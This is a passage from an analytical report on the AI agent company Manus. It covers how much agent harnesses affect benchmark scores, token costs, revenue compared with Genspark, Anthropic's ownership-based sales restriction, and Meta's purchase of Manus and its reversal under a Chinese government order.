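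*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found the same dependence with newer models. It tested five of them on levels 1 and 2 in three harnesses: a simple loop, one that planned before acting, and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. For Claude Opus 4.7 at level 2, the best harness beat the worst by 28 points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but among Anthropic's models the strongest gained the most from a better harness at level 2. However, the simple loop had different web tools from the other two harnesses, which may explain part of the gap.

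Coding tests give mixed results on how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, so the developer's own harness clearly helped. But when *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, the success rates differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance.

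The kind of task may explain some of this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different harnesses, with higher numbers meaning more similar rankings. The figure was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results by running code, but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests whether they can use websites. The second estimate is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. If harnesses do matter more on the web than in code, a general agent like Manus has more to gain from a good harness than a coding agent does.

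More recent results suggest a larger role for the model. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks, from parsing financial filings to laying out circuit boards. In November 2026, MiniMax M3.1 Flash completed 29.5% of them in both the Codex and Claude Code harnesses. In Claude Code, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 43.4%, about 14 points more, and Hunyuan Hy4, from the Chinese company Tencent, completed 41%. Only MiniMax's model ran in two harnesses, though, and both came from leading developers, so the results don't show what happens in a bad harness. They do suggest that a good harness can work almost as well with another developer's model.

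Harnesses with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models on 642 coding tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses. For a company that buys tokens from its competitors, a harness that halves token use may be worth more than a few points on a benchmark.

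## What revenue, supply and the Meta sale showed

Manus's annualized revenue grew about fivefold between August 2025 and mid-2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic did not take its customers in that time, even though they were selling agents of their own. It is far less clear how much of the money Butterfly Effect kept, because the company is private and most of the figures come from its own announcements or from unnamed people.

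### Revenue

Ji Yichao gave the first revenue figure at an event in Singapore on 20 August 2025. TechNode (2025) reported it as $90 million in annualized revenue, five months after Manus began charging. Annualized revenue projects a full year from recent income, so it depends heavily on what a company counts as income. According to Zhang (2025), Ji said that annual subscriptions paid in advance should not count, and Xiao Hong said that a wrong calculation could have pushed the figure above $120 million.

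On 17 December, Manus announced $100 million in recurring revenue, or more than $125 million including usage-based and other income. It had 105 employees and had been growing by more than 20% a month since releasing version 1.5 in October.

Huxiu's *Manus完成超5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元，宣布重返北京大规模招聘* (2026), citing Caixin and The Information, puts recurring revenue at $400 million to $500 million at the end of June 2026. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title is in Singapore dollars, gives about $500 million. These two press reports agree partly because both cite The Information. Sacra, the research firm that published Asplund's profile, estimates $450 million.

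Genspark, which also rents most of its models, grew quickly too. Asplund's profile put its annualized revenue at $36 million in May 2025. It passed $50 million in late September, according to Pandaily's *Genspark Secures $275M Series B at $1.25B Valuation, Accelerates AI Workspace Push*. Genspark (2026) announced in January that it had passed $100 million, and said in a June release that it had added another $150 million in the first three months of 2026. By then it was using more than 70 models and had over 6,000 business customers.

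| Period | Manus | Genspark |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | no figure | $36 million |
| August to September 2025 | $90 million | over $50 million |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | $100–125 million | over $100 million |
| March to June 2026 | $400–500 million | $250 million |

OpenAI had a far larger audience than either startup, but its first general agent did poorly. The Information reported that ChatGPT agent had about four million weekly users around its launch in July 2025, or 11% of paying ChatGPT users, but fewer than one million within a few months. A person with knowledge of the project said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. The reduced forecast was still more than ten times Manus's annualized revenue in December, though it may have covered more than ChatGPT agent.

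OpenAI did much better in 2026. In July it estimated that Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, which works across a person's apps and files, had about ten million weekly users combined, according to The Next Web (2026). More than a million people were using Codex for work other than software. Manus publishes its revenue but not its weekly users, so the two companies are hard to compare. But the market was growing so fast that Manus could have multiplied its revenue by five and still lost share.

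### What Manus paid for its models

The only reported figure for Manus's payments comes from its first weeks, in March 2025, when two people with direct knowledge told The Information that it was paying Anthropic an average of $2 per task. Manus was not yet charging users, and it limited invitations to keep the cost down. If the cost per task had stayed the same when Manus later charged $2 to $9 a task, Anthropic would have received between about a fifth of the price and all of it.

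There is no reliable figure for the profit margin. Huo Ruyun, in a column for the Chinese site DoNews (2026), gives a gross margin of about 50% without a source. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) gives the same number in a blog post, but explains in a footnote that he assumed it because it was typical of companies selling agents by subscription.

A rough calculation suggests that the margin in 2025 could have been much lower. Manus said in December that it had processed 147 trillion tokens since launch. In the earlier example of a 50-call task, input with caching cost about $0.40 per million tokens. At that rate, the whole amount would have cost

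147 million × $0.40 ≈ $59 million,

since 147 trillion tokens is 147 million batches of a million. Now suppose that annualized revenue rose steadily from zero at launch to $90 million in August and $125 million in December. Manus would have taken in about $55 million over the same period, slightly less than the bill. It may have paid well below list price or sent easy steps to cheaper models. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the higher price of output text and the cost of the cloud computers. It is much too crude to establish a margin, but it is a reason to distrust the 50%.

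Butterfly Effect has since worked to lower its costs. It rebuilt the harness for Manus 2.0, released in September 2026, and in the company's own test the new version used 23.2% fewer tokens and cost 32% less to run. Huxiu notes that these results come from a single test configuration, not an average over many tasks.

### Access to American models

A supplier can also refuse to sell. Claude and OpenAI's products were not available in China, and Manus got around this by selling only abroad. But it was still unclear whether American suppliers and customers would deal with a company founded in China.

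In April 2025 the Silicon Valley investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Butterfly Effect at $500 million. Osawa reports in *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal* that the company's leaders then discussed a headquarters outside China, and takes this as a sign that they didn't want the company's Chinese roots to limit its business in the United States. The company moved to Singapore in the middle of the year. Asplund writes that it also closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan and laid off staff there.

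Anthropic tightened its regional sales restrictions on 4 September. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from China were getting around the regional ban through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. RTÉ reported that the new rule excluded any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. The Decoder cited a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese companies were using subsidiaries in Singapore to obtain American technology.

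Under this rule, access to Claude depended on who owned a company, so a Singapore address alone was no protection. Benchmark was Butterfly Effect's largest shareholder before the Meta sale. Ji was still recommending Claude for coding in October, a month after the rule changed, so Manus had apparently kept its access. But that access depended on Chinese ownership staying below a limit that a competitor had set and could change.

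### The sale to Meta and its reversal

Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta planned to put general agents into its consumer and business products, while Manus continued to sell subscriptions through its own app and website.

On 27 April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal. A group of former investors, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent acquired its former stake and became the largest shareholder.

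Manus announced its independence on 1 September, with its founders in charge. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) says that the transition had involved backing up and restoring data. On 8 October, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. It did not disclose a valuation, according to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026). *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report for the $4 billion valuation.

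Dividing each price by annualized revenue makes the deals easier to compare.

| Deal | Price or valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta buys Manus, December 2025 | $2 billion | $100–125 million | 16–20 |
| Manus raises money, October 2026 | $4 billion | $400–500 million (June) | 8–10 |
| Genspark raises money, November 2025 | $1.25 billion | over $50 million (September) | up to 25 |
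| Genspark raises money, March 2026 | $1.6 billion | over $200 million | up to 8 |
| Genspark raises money, June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $250 million (March) | about 10 |

Manus's revenue multiple roughly halved, but investors had not necessarily lost confidence in Manus in particular, because Genspark's multiple fell at least as far without a cancelled sale. The October figure for Manus is also accurate only if its revenue hadn't changed since June. If Manus had lost enough business after leaving Meta to bring annualized revenue down to $250 million, investors would have been paying 16 times revenue, about the same multiple as Meta paid. The $2 billion buyback, at only four or five times revenue, doesn't indicate the company's value, because the investors were returning Meta's money under a government order rather than bidding for Manus on an open market.

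The sale can be taken as proof that the product was valuable. Meta had its own models and many engineers, but still paid over $2 billion for an agent that ran on other companies' models. M.G. Siegler's *Manus: The Hands of AI Fate* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Manus was already seeking money at a $2 billion valuation when Meta approached. If investors would have agreed to that valuation, Manus was worth about as much on its own as it was to a model developer.

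The sale can also be taken as a sign that Butterfly Effect did not expect to survive on its own. Xiao Hong said that joining Meta would let the company build on "a stronger, more sustainable foundation". Anthropic's new ownership rule could one day have cut off Manus's access to Claude, so Xiao had a reason to mean this, though founders usually say something similar when they sell.

But Meta was a strange choice for a company that mainly needed a better model. Siegler named Meta and Apple as the big technology companies with the worst 2025 in AI. Sacra's profile of Manus, which has revenue estimates up to June 2026, still describes it as running on Claude. Meta's advantages were money and a huge number of business customers. Less than two months after the purchase, it added Manus to Ads Manager, its tool for buying ads, which has more than ten million advertisers. Huo writes in the DoNews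 column that WhatsApp Business and Instagram followed.

Much of Manus's later growth therefore came while it belonged to Meta. Guo Tao, an adviser to the Wuhan city government whom Huo quotes, expects growth to slow sharply if the revenue depended heavily on Meta. Neither company has given a breakdown. Manus was growing by 20% a month before the sale, and at that rate its $100 million to $125 million in mid-December would have become about $330 million to $410 million by the end of June, only somewhat less than the reported $400 million to $500 million. Companies rarely keep up 20% a month for long, though, and Manus might have slowed without Meta. Genspark's revenue grew two and a half times in three months with no such owner, so demand for these products was strong in any case. Meta probably added to the growth but did not create most of it. Revenue for the last months of 2026 will be a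 better test, because Manus now has to find all its own customers.

Meta's actions after losing Manus support the other side of the argument. It stepped up work on its own agent, and the resulting app, Muse, passed five million downloads within 22 days. Meta may have learned a good deal from owning Manus, but it had a popular replacement less than half a year after the Chinese order. Manus had therefore saved Meta time without giving it anything it couldn't build itself.

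### The market Manus returned to

Xiao Hong pointed out in September 2026 that neither Codex nor Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, existed when his team made Manus. By the time Manus was independent again, both were established products, and Meta had Muse. OpenAI released dots, an always-on agent, in response to Muse. Manus also faced free competition from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines.

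The company responded by launching Manus 2.0 and a separate assistant called Cue on 28 September. Manus 2.0 includes a cloud computer that stays on after the user's own machine is off, so files, installed programs and running jobs remain in place. Manus 2.0 can also start a job when an outside event occurs. Its desktop program became a shared workspace where a user can, for example, correct a video on the timeline and hand it back to the agent. Cue, which is meant for private life, gives each agent its own telephone number, email address, wallet and computer. The agent can answer calls, spend money within a budget and divide work with other agents in a group chat.

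Xiao compares the business to selling computers, which people buy for work but would find dull if they couldn't also play games or watch videos on them. The company is betting on a general product while competitors have their own ways of reaching users. A general product can leave people unsure what to use it for, as happened with ChatGPT agent in 2025, although agents have improved a great deal since then.

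Butterfly Effect is also preparing a version for China, after giving up on one in 2025. It advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, and Xiao received more than a thousand CVs in a day. One of the most sought-after positions is for engineers to work on the harness. Xiao has said he hopes to work with others on the Chinese version, but the company has not named the model makers.

Chinese models may matter for the foreign version too. Tencent is now the largest shareholder, and several other investors in the buyback and the October round have roots in China. If Chinese companies together own more than half of Butterfly Effect, Anthropic's rule would bar it from using Claude. The exact shareholdings are not public, and it is unclear whether Manus still has access to Claude. Losing it would hurt less than in 2025, because the best Chinese models are now much closer to it, as Hunyuan Hy4's result on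 *Agents' Last Exam* suggests. But Hunyuan belongs to Tencent, which also sells a competing agent, so Butterfly Effect could end up with the same kind of dependence on a different supplier.

That agent, WorkBuddy, leads the Chinese market for office agents on personal computers, with almost 21 million visits a month. Alibaba has combined three agents into Qianwen Office and connected it closely to DingTalk, its workplace messaging service. ByteDance has moved the team behind Feishu, its equivalent of DingTalk, into the group that runs its Doubao assistant, and launched a set of work products under the Doubao name. All three companies can add an agent to services people already use, while Butterfly Effect has to persuade people to pay for a standalone agent.

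Huo argues that independence could be an advantage, since Manus can choose among models and connect to services from rival companies. This argument seems more convincing abroad than in China, where consumers are reluctant to pay for software. The research firm IDC, which Huo cites, expects Chinese companies to spend 44.9 billion yuan on agents in 2026, compared with a few billion yuan for the consumer market. Butterfly Effect would probably have to sell to businesses there, many of which already keep their files, messages and staff permissions in DingTalk or Feishu.
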